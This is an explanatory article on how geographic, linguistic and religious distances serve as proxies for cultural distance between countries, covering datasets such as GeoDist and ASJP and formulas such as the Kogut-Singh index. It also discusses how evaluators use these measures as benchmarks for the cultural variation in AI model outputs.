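# Geographic, linguistic and religious distance as measures of cultural distance, and their use in checking AI

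## What cultural distance means and why it is estimated indirectly

Cultural distance is a single number that measures how much two populations, usually two countries, differ in values, beliefs and practices. It combines many differences, such as how people raise children, whom they trust and how often they pray, so that researchers can use them in an equation.

The direct way to measure the cultural distance between two countries is to ask people in both the same questions and compare their answers. The usual source is the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values and beliefs with national samples from many countries. Researchers often use a proxy instead, which is a quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure. The common proxies for cultural distance are how far apart two countries lie, how distantly related their languages are and how little their religions overlap.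 People who evaluate AI systems now use the same distances to check whether what a model writes about different countries varies as human cultures do.

Each distance belongs to a pair of countries, and each pair counts as one observation. With n countries there are n(n-1)/2 pairs, so 40 countries give 780. A distance matrix is a table of the distances for every pair. The small one below uses distances that Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) computed from WVS answers in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*. Their scale runs from 0 (identical) to 1.

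| | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 0.150 | 0.115 |
| China | 0.150 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0 |

A distance matrix contains much more information than any one of its columns. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but they are 0.261 from each other, farther than either is from the United States or China.

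When an evaluator compares AI outputs with a set of distances, that set is the benchmark. The comparison is usually a correlation, written r, which runs from -1 to 1. At 1, the two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line; at 0, there is no straight-line relation between them. The square of r gives the share of variance that the two sets have in common. For example, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2015), in *Ancestry, Language and Culture*, found r = 0.27 between countries' genetic distance and their distance in World Values Survey answers, so genetic distance accounts for about 7 per cent (0.27 squared) of the variation in the survey distances. It matters a good deal for AI that r does not depend on the overall size of the distances. If every distance in one matrix shrinks by half, r stays the same.

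### Who needs the number

The idea came out of the study of trade. In 1956 the economist Wilfred Beckerman noticed that European countries concentrated their trade on near neighbours more than transport costs and tariffs could explain. He suggested that an Italian manufacturer might pay no more to ship a raw material from Turkey than from Switzerland, yet still be more likely to have Swiss contacts, partly because there were fewer language difficulties. He called this "psychic distance". Researchers at Uppsala University took up the term in the 1970s to explain the order in which firms enter foreign markets. According to *The Psychic Distance Concept* (2016), firms in their model begin with the most familiar markets.

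The term's meaning changed over time. Håkanson and Ambos (2008), in *The Antecedents of Psychic Distance*, recount how the Uppsala group replaced Beckerman's focus on perceptions with statistics on language, culture, economic development and trade. In 1988, Bruce Kogut and Harbir Singh proposed a simpler index. It takes the difference between two countries' scores on each of Hofstede's cultural dimensions (national scores for traits such as individualism, originally from surveys of IBM staff), squares it, divides it by that dimension's variance and averages the results across dimensions. Business researchers adopted the Kogut-Singh index as the standard measure of both cultural and psychic distance, often without separating the two.

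Håkanson and Ambos returned to asking people directly, surveying more than 1,600 respondents in 25 large economies about how distant the other countries seemed. This produced 600 distances rather than 300, because people in country A may not see B as being as distant as people in B see A. Geographic distance accounted for the largest share of the explained variance, and the Kogut-Singh index on its own predicted perceptions poorly. This is good evidence that geography tracks how foreign a country *seems*, but it doesn't establish whether geography tracks actual differences in values.

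The best-known treatment of distance for managers is the CAGE framework, which Ghemawat set out in *Distance Still Matters* (2001). It covers cultural, administrative, geographic and economic distance. His cautionary example is Star TV, which broadcast English-language programmes to Asia by satellite. Satellites overcame the geographic distance, but mass audiences generally prefer local programming, and the company lost about $500 million in the fiscal years 1996 to 1999. Ghemawat also cites estimates by the economists Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose that a common language triples trade between two countries, other things equal, and that countries 5,000 miles apart trade only a fifth as much as they would at 1,000 miles. In CAGE, language and religion are components of cultural distance, while geographic distance is a separate barrier, not a proxy for culture.

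Economists who study the spread of technology are also interested in cultural distance. If new methods spread more easily between similar societies, cultural distance helps explain why some countries adopt them late.

Most samples in psychology come from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies, especially the United States, so psychologists need to know which other countries would make an informative comparison. Muthukrishna and colleagues built their measure for this purpose. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* applies it to a large replication project in psychology to judge how varied the project's samples were, and *The "WEIRDEST" Organizations in the World* does the same for research on organisations.

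AI evaluators are the newest users of cultural distance measures. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate how people in 90 societies rate everyday behaviour, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in various situations. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. Evaluators need an outside measure of how much countries differ to detect this, because it doesn't show when they read a model's answers one country at a time.

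### Why proxies are attractive

Cultural distance is estimated indirectly mainly because surveys cover fewer countries than the indirect measures do. Spolaore and Wacziarg could compute survey distances for 74 countries (2,701 pairs). Their language distances covered 157 countries (12,246 pairs), and one of their religious measures covered 197 (19,306 pairs). Geographic distance can be calculated between any two places.

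The gap is a problem for AI evaluation because a prompt can name any country, whether or not the WVS covers it. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) collected model outputs for 193 nationalities but had WVS data for only 64 countries, which is roughly 2,000 of 18,500 possible pairs. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) examined how models represent 75 countries internally. The WVS covered 43 of them, so only about a third of the pairs could be compared.

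Proxies are also easier to obtain. A survey with national samples takes years of fieldwork, whereas anyone can measure the distance between two capitals on a map, and other researchers have already compiled data on each country's languages and religions.

Proxies also do not depend on how people fill in questionnaires. Muthukrishna and colleagues note that answering styles differ markedly between societies, so people who give more emphatic answers than their neighbours may not hold their beliefs more strongly. Questionnaire-based methods are also difficult to apply when the AI output is free text. *Crossing Boundaries* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2025) argues that methods tied to particular questionnaires do not carry over well to other tasks. It tests its own text measures on recipes, comparing how cooks in different countries adapt the same dish, and checks the results against geographic,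 linguistic and religious distances as well as a survey-based one.

### Why a proxy should work at all

The proxies are useful only if they are connected with culture, and the case for a connection rests on inheritance. Most people learn their language, their religion and many of their habits from parents and other close relatives, with some change in each generation, so populations that separated long ago have had more time to diverge.

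Spolaore and Wacziarg turn this into a small model in which a population's culture is a point on a line. In each period, the point shifts up or down with equal probability, by an amount fixed for that period and independently of other populations. Populations 1 and 2 are like siblings because they separated recently. Population 3 is more like a cousin because its ancestors split off earlier from the common ancestors of 1 and 2. Between the first split and the second, each of the two lineages shifts by ε′. After the second split, each of the three populations shifts by ε.

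Only the later period affects the distance between populations 1 and 2. They are equally likely to shift in the same direction, which gives a distance of 0, or in opposite directions, which gives a distance of 2ε. The expected distance is therefore ε.

For populations 1 and 3 both periods count, and there are five possible outcomes:

| Earlier shifts | Later shifts | Probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
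| Same direction | Same direction | 1/4 | 0 |
| Same direction | Opposite directions | 1/4 | 2ε |
| Opposite directions | Same direction | 1/4 | 2ε′ |
| Opposite directions | Opposite, adding to the earlier gap | 1/8 | 2ε′ + 2ε |
| Opposite directions | Opposite, working against the earlier gap | 1/8 | difference between 2ε′ and 2ε |

Multiplying each distance by its probability and adding the products gives the larger of ε′/2 + ε and ε′ + ε/2. This value always exceeds ε, so the distant pair has the greater expected distance.

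The rule holds for expected distances, but not in every case. If both shifts are 1, the expected distances are 1 for the close pair and 1.5 for the distant one. But if the process ran many times, populations 1 and 3 would end up further apart than 1 and 2 in only 6 cases out of 16. The distances would be equal in 7 cases, and in the other 3 the "cousins" would be culturally closer than the "siblings". A single pair of countries that breaks the rule is therefore not evidence against the model, which predicts a tendency across many pairs.

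To test the prediction, researchers need to know how long ago populations separated. Most of human history has no records of this, so they use genetic distance instead. Geneticists compare how common each variant of a gene is in two populations, using neutral genes, whose frequencies change mostly by chance. In one early study that Spolaore and Wacziarg cite, the variant behind blood group B makes up 10 per cent of copies of the gene among the English, 14 per cent among the French and 25 per cent among the Turks. A single gene is weak evidence, but across many genes the differences build up steadily enough to estimate the time since two populations split. The standard measure, F<sub>ST</sub>, is 0 when two populations have identical frequencies. If chance alone changes the frequencies, small values of F<sub>ST</sub> are roughly t/2N, where t is the number of generations since the split and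 N is the effective size of each population (roughly, the number of people who have children). Among 42 populations worldwide, F<sub>ST</sub> ranges from 0.0021, between the Danes and the English, to 0.4573, between the Mbuti of Central Africa and Papua New Guineans.

Genetic distance is used here to measure the time since populations separated. The argument does not require that genes cause values, and neutral genes are a sensible choice because they have little effect. Language and religion are also inherited and carry traces of old separations. Geographic distance can serve the same purpose because ancient migrations left populations that live far apart less closely related on average.

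### What breaks the link

The model leaves out contact between populations after they split, which has been common in real history. Spolaore and Wacziarg, writing for the economics site VoxEU, distinguish vertical transmission, in which traits pass from one generation to the next, from horizontal transmission, in which people take up traits from others around them.

Conquest can change a population's language without changing its ancestry much. The Magyars brought a Uralic language to Hungary, but Hungarians remain genetically very close to Slavic neighbours such as the Poles. Many people in Spanish-speaking Latin America descend from Amerindian populations. Migration, forced or free, has similar effects. For example, the descendants of enslaved West Africans in the Americas do not speak their ancestors' languages. Conquest and migration therefore weaken the statistical link between genetic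 and linguistic distance. Across all countries, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of spread) in genetic distance goes with an increase of 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in language-tree distance. When Spolaore and Wacziarg left out the Americas and Oceania, the figure rose to between 0.29 and 0.41.

Religion is easier to change than language. Whole populations switched during the Protestant Reformation, and colonial powers often forced conversions, so religious distance may reflect a recent event rather than a long separation.

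Borrowing between cultures can also make genetic distance a poor proxy for cultural distance. Muthukrishna and colleagues note that Hong Kong is about forty times closer to China than to Britain genetically but, after more than a century of British rule, is culturally similar to both. Borrowing does not weaken every proxy, because when neighbours copy each other, culture follows geography more closely and ancestry less. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), a comparison of word meanings in 81 languages, is consistent with this. Less closely related languages differed more in meaning, even after the analysis allowed for geography. Words for social and cultural matters also differed more between languages that were geographically further apart, while other kinds of words showed no consistent geographic pattern.

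### The question for AI

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to describe a typical wedding in each of 40 countries, then scores how much each pair of descriptions differs. That gives 780 scores to compare with the 780 distances in a benchmark. Should the descriptions differ most for the countries that are furthest apart?

Bhatt and Diaz ran a similar test in 2024, using children's stories and short explanations instead of weddings, with survey distances as the benchmark. They found only a weak relation in the models of that time. For weddings, the inheritance model gives a reason to expect a positive correlation over the 780 pairs, if the descriptions are accurate and wedding customs pass down the way other traits do. The expected strength of the correlation probably depends on the proxy. Ghemawat observes that religion affects what people eat but not which cement they buy. A wedding is often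 a religious rite, so religious distance may be a better guide here than geographic distance. The expectation is much weaker for a single pair. Sydney and London are some 17,000 kilometres apart, but an accurate model could describe an Australian wedding and a British one in nearly the same words.

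## Measuring geographic distance between countries

Countries cover large areas, so the distance between two of them depends on which points are used to represent them. The distance from Australia to Britain is 17,000 kilometres if it is measured from Sydney to London, but another city could represent Australia, such as its capital, Canberra.

Many researchers take distances from GeoDist, a free dataset from CEPII, a French research centre for international economics. Mayer and Zignago (2011), in *Notes on CEPII's distances measures*, describe how they built it. GeoDist covers 225 countries and territories and has four distances for most pairs: one between the most populous cities, one between the capitals, and two averages of the distances between many cities. It was made for studying trade, but other fields use it too. Muthukrishna and colleagues, for instance, compared all four distances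 with their survey-based measure of cultural distance.

### Which city stands for a country

To measure the distance between two countries, trade economists have usually represented each by its capital, its largest city or, occasionally, a big city near its middle. Paris works for France by any of these criteria, but the choice is less clear for the United States. Head and Mayer (2002), in *Illusory Border Effects*, point out that one could argue for Washington, New York or St. Louis, and that most studies use Chicago.

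Choosing between the capital and the main city makes little difference when countries are small, far apart or dominated by one city, but it matters for close neighbours whose people are spread out. In GeoDist the main city of Germany is Essen, because Mayer and Zignago count the whole built-up area around it as one city. Vienna is about 520 km from Berlin but about 760 km from Essen, so using Essen instead of Berlin increases the measured distance between Austria and Germany by nearly half.

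Only 13 of the 225 countries, including the United States, Brazil, Nigeria, Turkey and Australia, have a main city that is not the capital. But each country belongs to 224 pairs, so the choice between main city and capital affects about 11 per cent of all pairs.

### From coordinates to kilometres

The usual distance between two cities is the great-circle distance, the shortest path over the surface of a sphere. If φ is a city's latitude, λ its longitude and R the radius of the Earth (about 6,371 km), then

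d = R × arccos(sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos(λ₁ − λ₂))

The formula includes cosines because lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles. Oslo and Helsinki both lie near 60° north and differ by about 14 degrees of longitude, and the formula gives a distance of 790 km between them. Two cities on the equator with the same difference in longitude would be twice as far apart.

CEPII has since built a larger database with yearly data, documented in *The CEPII Gravity Database* (Conte, Cotterlaz and Mayer, 2023). The new database measures distances on a slightly flattened sphere instead of a perfect one, which changes them by at most about half a per cent. It also updates city populations every five years, though the largest city changed in only 19 of 252 countries between 1948 and 2020.

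### Averages over many cities

For the other two GeoDist measures, Mayer and Zignago take up to 25 of the largest cities in each country, compute the distance between every city in one country and every city in the other, and average the results. Larger cities count for more. The formula, which comes from Head and Mayer, is

d<sub>AB</sub> = ( Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>l</sub> p<sub>k</sub> q<sub>l</sub> d<sub>kl</sub><sup>θ</sup> )<sup>1/θ</sup>

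Here p<sub>k</sub> is the population share of city k in country A, q<sub>l</sub> is the share of city l in country B, and d<sub>kl</sub> is the distance between the two cities. The shares in each country add up to 1. The average is arithmetic when θ is 1 and harmonic when θ is −1.

Suppose country A has two cities of equal size, one 1,000 km and the other 3,000 km from the only city in country B.

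- Arithmetic: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 3,000 = 2,000 km
- Harmonic: 1 ÷ (0.5/1,000 + 0.5/3,000) = 1,500 km

The harmonic figure is lower because the nearer city has more influence on it. Head and Mayer chose this average for a reason specific to trade. They wanted the single distance that would reproduce the total trade between all the cities of two countries. In most of the studies they reviewed, trade was roughly inversely proportional to distance. If it were exactly so, the near city in the example would trade three times as much with country B as the far one, and together they would trade as much as one city of their combined size 1,500 km away. Conte and colleagues recommend the harmonic measure for the same reason.

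That reasoning applies to culture if countries become more alike through contact and contact declines with distance as trade does. If distance matters because it reflects how long ago two populations separated, the argument doesn't support preferring the harmonic average. The arithmetic average is then easier to interpret, because it is the expected distance between two city dwellers drawn at random, one from each country.

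The arithmetic and harmonic averages differ mainly for neighbouring countries. Head and Mayer calculated that for two identical countries side by side on a line, with people spread evenly along it, the arithmetic average is 39 per cent larger than the harmonic one. The gap is below 5 per cent once the countries' centres are more than two country-widths apart. How well each average agrees with survey answers has to be tested separately.

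GeoDist also includes a distance from each country to itself, which trade economists need to compare domestic with foreign trade. In the two single-city measures, this distance is 0.67 × √(area/π), or roughly 207 km for a country the size of Italy. In a matrix of cultural distances, the distance from a country to itself is zero by definition, so an evaluator should leave these entries out.

### Kilometres, logarithms or a border

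An evaluator must decide whether to use the distances in kilometres or transform them first. In kilometres, the step from 5,000 to 10,000 counts ten times as much as the step from 500 to 1,000. In logarithms, the two steps count the same, because each is a doubling. With square roots, the longer step counts about three times as much. *Neighbors and relatives* (Törö, Suni and Šimko, 2025), a study of how the world's languages sound, used square roots because its distances were unevenly spread.

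Using the logarithm of distance makes sense if cultural differences grow mostly over the first few thousand kilometres. It affects Pearson's r but not a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances.

A border variable is cruder. It is 1 if two countries touch and 0 if they don't, so Italy and Tunisia get the same value as Italy and New Zealand. But it may capture things that kilometres miss, such as daily traffic, cross-border marriages and shared television. Spolaore and Wacziarg included one in their regressions alongside genetic distance, kilometres and other geographic variables. Countries with a common border were closer in their survey answers by about one standard deviation, a large difference.

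Head and Mayer are sceptical of border variables in trade research, which they say many authors include "simply out of deference to common practice". They argue that the distance between two central cities exaggerates the effective distance between neighbouring countries, so a border variable partly corrects a measurement error. A border variable could also correct an error in studies of culture that use plain kilometres, as Spolaore and Wacziarg did. If cultural differences rise steeply with distance at first and then level off, a straight line will predict too large a difference for neighbours, and the border variable will reflect that error. An evaluator can check for this by using the logarithm of distance instead and seeing whether the effect of the border shrinks.

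### Shared seas, latitude and longitude

Spolaore and Wacziarg also recorded whether two countries border the same sea or ocean. Across all countries, pairs that did had more closely related languages, by 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference fell to 0.021 when they left out the Americas and Oceania, so much of it is probably due to colonial settlement across the Atlantic, as with Britain and the United States or Portugal and Brazil. Contact by sea may explain some of the rest, since ships were long the cheapest way to travel.

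Researchers use differences in latitude as a proxy for differences in climate, which affects farming, diet and disease. The geographer Jared Diamond argued that crops and techniques spread easily from east to west across Eurasia because places at the same latitude have similar seasons. Spolaore and Wacziarg's earlier paper *The Diffusion of Development* gives this some support. In its analysis, which controlled for genetic distance, differences in latitude helped explain income gaps between countries, but distance in kilometres did not.

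Differences in latitude can mislead when used to compare climates. San Francisco and Melbourne are almost 76 degrees of latitude apart, but they are about equally far from the equator and both have mild winters. Distance from the equator, whether north or south, is a better measure for comparing climates.

Differences in longitude measure east-west separation and have no such direct link with climate. They need a correction near the 180° line. For example, Fiji and Samoa are about 10 degrees apart, but subtracting one longitude from the other gives about 350.

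Distance in kilometres overlaps with differences in latitude and longitude, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. When Spolaore and Wacziarg put all three into the same regression, survey distance appeared to fall slightly as kilometres increased. Two countries that are far apart nearly always differ in latitude or longitude, so the regression has little information about the effect of kilometres alone, and this result is not good evidence that distance makes countries more alike. For a benchmark, a single distance is easier to defend than a mixture of all three.

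### When a language gets one point on the map

Some comparisons are between languages instead of countries, for example when an evaluator asks a model the same question in several languages. Language locations often come from Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages that gives each one a single pair of coordinates. A single point works tolerably for a language spoken in one valley, but it works badly for Hindi and Urdu, whose points are well apart even though their speakers live in overlapping areas of South Asia.

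Törö and colleagues fed recordings of 106 languages into a speech model and measured how far apart the languages lay in the model's internal representation. They then tried to predict those distances from geography and from how different the languages' basic words are. Hindi and Urdu were the closest pair, much closer than predicted. Törö and colleagues attribute the error partly to the fixed coordinates, which put distance between two languages that share territory.

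One remedy is to apply the weighted formula to speakers instead of citizens, but the result then depends heavily on the type of average. For example, two languages might each have their speakers split equally between the same two cities, 1,000 km apart. Mayer and Zignago mention a convention that treats a city as 32 km from itself, to allow for its width. With that figure, the arithmetic average puts the languages 516 km apart, even though their speakers live in the same places. The harmonic average gives 62 km, which is much closer to the truth.

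Languages that have spread around the world are a harder case. A single point in England says almost nothing about where people speak English.

### Where the map misleads

Geographic distance can be a poor guide to cultural distance even when it is measured accurately, and settler societies are the plainest example. Europeans who moved to other continents took their languages, churches and laws with them, which is why Australia can be culturally closer to the United States than Mexico is, even though Mexico borders the United States.

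Settlement on this scale can reverse a worldwide pattern. Among the countries of Africa, Asia and Europe, Spolaore and Wacziarg found that a larger difference in latitude went with a larger religious distance on all four of their religious measures, other things equal. Adding the Americas and Oceania made the relation negative on three measures and eliminated it on the fourth. A single case can do the same in a small sample. Among the eight Germanic languages that Törö and colleagues studied, those further apart on the map had slightly more similar vocabularies (r = −0.22). Without Afrikaans, which descends from the Dutch of settlers in southern Africa, the correlation was 0.38, in the expected direction.

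Empires also linked places that received few settlers. GeoDist includes a variable that equals 1 for pairs of countries that were long part of the same state or administrative unit, as Mexico and the Philippines were. Their capitals are more than 14,000 km apart, but Spain governed the Philippines as part of the viceroyalty of New Spain, whose seat was Mexico City. Both countries are still mainly Catholic, though an evaluator who relied on geographic distance alone would expect them to have very little in common.

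Physical barriers keep apart people who live fairly close together. Great-circle distance leaves out the detours travellers had to make around mountains and deserts. When Törö and colleagues drew lines on a map between the languages that sounded most alike, none crossed the Sahara, while many joined North Africa to West Asia. South Asian languages formed a nearly separate group, which the researchers suggest could be due to the Himalayas and the Hindu Kush.

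Political borders can separate people too, even when they are open. Head and Mayer cite a finding that in 1988 Canadian provinces traded about 20 times as much with each other as with American states of the same size and at the same distance. Closed borders separate people more. Seoul and Pyongyang are less than 200 km apart, but hardly anyone has been able to travel freely between them since the Korean War. A variable that records only whether two countries share a border gives the two Koreas the same value as France and Belgium.

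## Measuring linguistic distance between countries

Linguistic distance corrects some of the errors made when geographic distance is used to measure cultural distance. Australia and Britain are far apart, but most people in both countries grow up speaking English, so the linguistic distance between them is close to zero. Measures of linguistic distance range from a yes or no for whether two countries share a language to calculations that compare individual words letter by letter.

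### Sharing a language

Whether two countries share a language depends on what counts as a country's language. In *Native language, spoken language, translation and trade*, Mélitz and Toubal (2012) built separate measures for the official, native and spoken languages of 195 countries.

Their official-language measure is 1 if two countries share an official language and 0 if they don't. They counted at most two official languages per country, choosing the two most important in world trade if there were more. Singapore therefore has English and Chinese but not Malay. They also counted French for Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia, which dropped it as an official language after independence but still used it widely in government and the media.

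The native-language distance between two countries is 1 minus the probability that two people drawn at random, one from each country, grew up with the same language. This probability is the sum, across all languages, of each language's share of native speakers in one country multiplied by its share in the other. If half of country A and 40 per cent of country B are native Spanish speakers, and the countries have no other native language in common, the probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the distance is 0.8.

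Spoken languages include second languages, and here the same sum counts some people twice. A Dutch and a Belgian person may be able to talk in Dutch, German or French, and the raw total for the Netherlands and Belgium (with Luxembourg) is 1.645, which is impossible for a probability. Mélitz and Toubal corrected for this by taking the language that contributes most, m, and shrinking the contribution of all the others, r:

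probability = m + r × (1 − m)

If one language contributes 0.6 and another 0.3, the result is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72 instead of 0.9.

The choice between these measures matters because they are only moderately correlated. Across country pairs, the official-language measure has a correlation of 0.54 with the native-language measure and 0.56 with the spoken-language measure. Mélitz and Toubal attribute these low correlations mainly to countries with many languages, where few people may speak the official one. The correlation between the native-language and spoken-language measures is 0.68. It is not higher because so many people learn English, another European language or Arabic as a second language.

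Native language fits the inheritance argument best, while spoken language is closer to a measure of contact. Mélitz and Toubal estimate that at least two-thirds of the effect of language on trade comes from ease of communication rather than ethnic ties or trust. The extra trade between countries that share a language is therefore weak evidence that their cultures are alike.

None of these measures accounts for how similar two languages are. They treat German and Dutch as being as different as German and Japanese.

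### Counting branches on a family tree

Linguists group languages into families and divide each family into successively smaller branches. Ethnologue, another catalogue of the world's languages, places French and Italian in the same four branches: Indo-European, Italic, Romance and Italo-Western. It then separates them, placing Italian in Italo-Dalmatian and French in Western.

Spolaore and Wacziarg turn the number of shared branches, n, into a distance between 0 and 1. The largest possible number in their data is 15:

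d = √((15 − n)/15)

For French and Italian, d = √(11/15), or about 0.86. Languages from different families share no branches and have a distance of 1.

The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin came up with the idea of using the language tree as a proxy for culture. *Ethnic Structure and Cultural Diversity around the World* (Fearon, 2003) uses it to measure how different the ethnic groups within a country are. Greek and Turkish, the main languages of Cyprus, have no branches in common, while the languages of the Belarusian, Russian and Ukrainian groups in Belarus share three. Fearon calls the measure noisy but thinks it captures a real contrast between the two countries.

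To get from languages to countries, Spolaore and Wacziarg use both a plurality measure and a weighted one. The plurality measure compares only the largest language group in each country. The weighted measure uses every group. It starts from the expected number of shared branches between two people drawn at random, one from each country:

n<sub>w</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> s<sub>i</sub> t<sub>j</sub> n<sub>ij</sub>

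Here s<sub>i</sub> is the share of language i in one country, t<sub>j</sub> is the share of language j in the other, and n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of branches languages i and j have in common. The formula for d uses n<sub>w</sub> in place of n.

Suppose everyone in country A speaks French, while in country B 60 per cent speak French and 40 per cent speak an unrelated language. If a shared language counts as 15 branches, the plurality distance is 0, because French is the largest language in both. The expected number of shared branches is 0.6 × 15 = 9, so the weighted distance is √(6/15) = 0.63. This is more than the average distance between two random people, one from each country, which is 0.4, because Spolaore and Wacziarg average the branches before they take the square root. An evaluator who wants the expected distance can get it by calculating d for each pair of languages before averaging.

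Under the weighted measure, two countries with the same mix of languages have a distance above zero, because two people chosen at random, one from each country, may speak different languages. The plurality and weighted measures are still closely correlated, at 0.93.

A weakness of every tree-based distance is that some language families are divided more finely than others. Russian and Ukrainian belong to the same final branch, East Slavic, but that branch is only three levels down the tree, so their distance is 0.89, slightly more than the distance between French and Italian. Most of the languages of Tanzania's many small ethnic groups share eight levels, which gives a distance of 0.68. Spolaore and Wacziarg add that a split counts the same whether it happened recently or thousands of years ago.

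Mélitz and Toubal had similar doubts about comparing branches across families, so they used only four levels of closeness: 0 for different families, 0.25 for different branches of one family (English and French), 0.5 for the same branch (English and German) and 0.75 for the same sub-branch (German and Dutch).

### Why most pairs look equally far apart

Across the 12,246 country pairs in Spolaore and Wacziarg's data, the weighted tree-based distance averages 0.970, with a standard deviation of 0.100. Because the maximum is 1, this average means that at least half of the pairs lie above 0.94, so the scale barely distinguishes between most pairs of countries.

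The distances are crowded together partly because most pairs of countries have main languages from different families or from distant parts of the same one. The formula adds to the crowding because sharing one branch barely reduces the distance. Hindi and English share only the Indo-European branch and have a distance of 0.97, while Hindi and Japanese share no branches and have a distance of 1.

Fearon argued for the opposite emphasis. He expected an early split in the tree to signify much more cultural difference, on average, than a late one, so the first shared branches should matter most. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite him for their formula, but in a draft from January 2003 he took the square root of the share of branches in common, as a measure of resemblance. Subtracting that from 1 gives very different distances:

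| Shared branches (n) | √((15 − n)/15) | 1 − √(n/15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both formulas rank country pairs in the same order, so the choice between them can change Pearson's r a lot but not a rank correlation. Neither formula can distinguish between the many pairs that share no branches.

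Crowding can produce a misleading result in a test of AI outputs. If 10 of an evaluator's 40 countries are Spanish-speaking, they make up 45 of the 780 pairs, and those 45 have distances near zero while most others are near 1. A model that wrote almost the same story for every Latin American country, and varied the rest at random, would show a positive correlation. The evaluator should repeat the calculation without the pairs that share a main language. If the correlation disappears, the model's outputs reflect whether countries share a language but not how closely related their languages are.

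### Comparing words

Measures that compare vocabulary have a finer scale. One method counts cognates, words that descend from the same ancestor, such as French *table* and Italian *tavola*, which both come from the Latin *tabula*. In 1992 Isidore Dyen, Joseph Kruskal and Paul Black published cognate judgements for 200 basic meanings across the Indo-European languages. The distance between two languages is the share of meanings for which their words are not cognate.

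Spolaore and Wacziarg's weighted cognate distance averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so it separates countries much better than the tree-based distance does. But it covers only 63 countries, because the data include only Indo-European languages. The two distances correlate at 0.82 across the 1,035 country pairs that have both. This is reassuring about the Indo-European tree, but it isn't evidence about the trees for African or Asian language families.

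Identifying cognates takes expert work that nobody has done for most language families. The Automated Similarity Judgment Program (ASJP), an international project, avoids this work by having a computer compare words directly. Holman, Brown and colleagues (2011) explain the method in *Automated Dating of the World's Language Families Based on Lexical Similarity*. It uses 40 basic meanings whose words tend to change slowly, and writes those words in a simple alphabet that ignores tone and vowel length.

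The program first finds the edit distance between two words, which is the fewest letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. In ASJP's alphabet, the Spanish word for "bone" is *weso* and the Italian word is *osso*. Replacing *w* with *o* and *e* with *s* turns the Spanish word into the Italian one, so the edit distance is 2, although Holman and colleagues count three changes for this pair. The program then divides the edit distance by the length of the longer word, here four letters, which gives 0.5. It does this for every meaning on the list and averages the results.

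Two languages may also have similar words by chance because they use similar sounds. To correct for this, ASJP divides the average distance between words with the same meaning by the average distance between words with different meanings. If those averages are 0.6 and 0.9, the lexical distance is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Unrelated languages score near 1, sometimes slightly above.

*Measures of lexical distance between languages* (2009) argues against the second division. It found that in the Austronesian family, which includes Malay and Hawaiian, closely related languages also resemble each other in which letters they use and in what order. Dividing by the distance between words with different meanings therefore removes some real evidence of relatedness. The division still seems sensible for a worldwide benchmark, because most pairs of languages are unrelated and chance resemblance is the larger problem.

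Coverage is no longer much of an obstacle, since *The ASJP Database* (Wichmann, Holman and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,540 word lists from 6,135 languages. According to ASJP's *Instructions*, the software by default leaves out known loanwords and any list with fewer than 28 usable meanings. Leaving out loanwords makes sense for tracing descent, but it also removes evidence of contact between cultures.

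Mélitz and Toubal used ASJP distances to build a measure of linguistic proximity between countries, which correlates at 0.84 with their four-level tree measure. An evaluator who subtracts this proximity from 1 will not get a reliable distance, because a proximity of 0 does not always mean that the languages have nothing in common. Mélitz and Toubal designed the measure to be used with their native-language measure, so it is also 0 when everyone in two countries has the same native language. They set it to 0 for 31 countries with many languages and no majority language, including India and South Africa, so subtracting from 1 would place India at the maximum distance from every other country.

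### Comparing grammars

Researchers in language technology often compare grammars instead of words. Many use URIEL, a database that Patrick Littell and colleagues released in 2017, and read it with software called lang2vec. URIEL describes each language as a long row of numbers, mostly 1s and 0s that record features such as whether the verb comes before the object. The distance between two languages depends on how much their rows differ. URIEL has separate distances for grammar, sounds, family and location. A successor, URIEL+, has data on more languages and lets users choose which features to include.

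Grammatical distance can differ from distance based on ancestry. Japanese and Turkish both put the verb at the end of the sentence and build words by adding strings of endings, so they are fairly close grammatically, although most linguists do not consider them related. Grammatical distance is useful for predicting how well a translation system trained on one language will handle another. It is a weaker basis for a cultural benchmark, because word order has no obvious connection with how people marry or raise children.

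Where a language's value for a feature is unknown, lang2vec can fill it in from similar languages, using family and location to help find them. A grammatical distance with many filled-in values therefore partly measures ancestry and geography, so an evaluator who compares grammatical, ancestral and geographic distances may overestimate how well they agree.

### One language, many societies

Languages that spread through conquest and settlement are now spoken in very different societies. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that linguistic distance can hardly distinguish Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. A finer measure of vocabulary does not help, since Americans and Australians use the same words for water, stone and bone. The same problem arises when comparing Spanish speakers in Spain and Paraguay, or French speakers in Quebec and Kinshasa.

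Arabic is an official language in both Tunisia and Saudi Arabia, though their laws on women and religion have long differed sharply. Everyday spoken Arabic also varies so much that a Moroccan and an Iraqi may struggle to understand each other. Separate word lists for each variety would show some of this variation, which is lost when all of them are labelled "Arabic".

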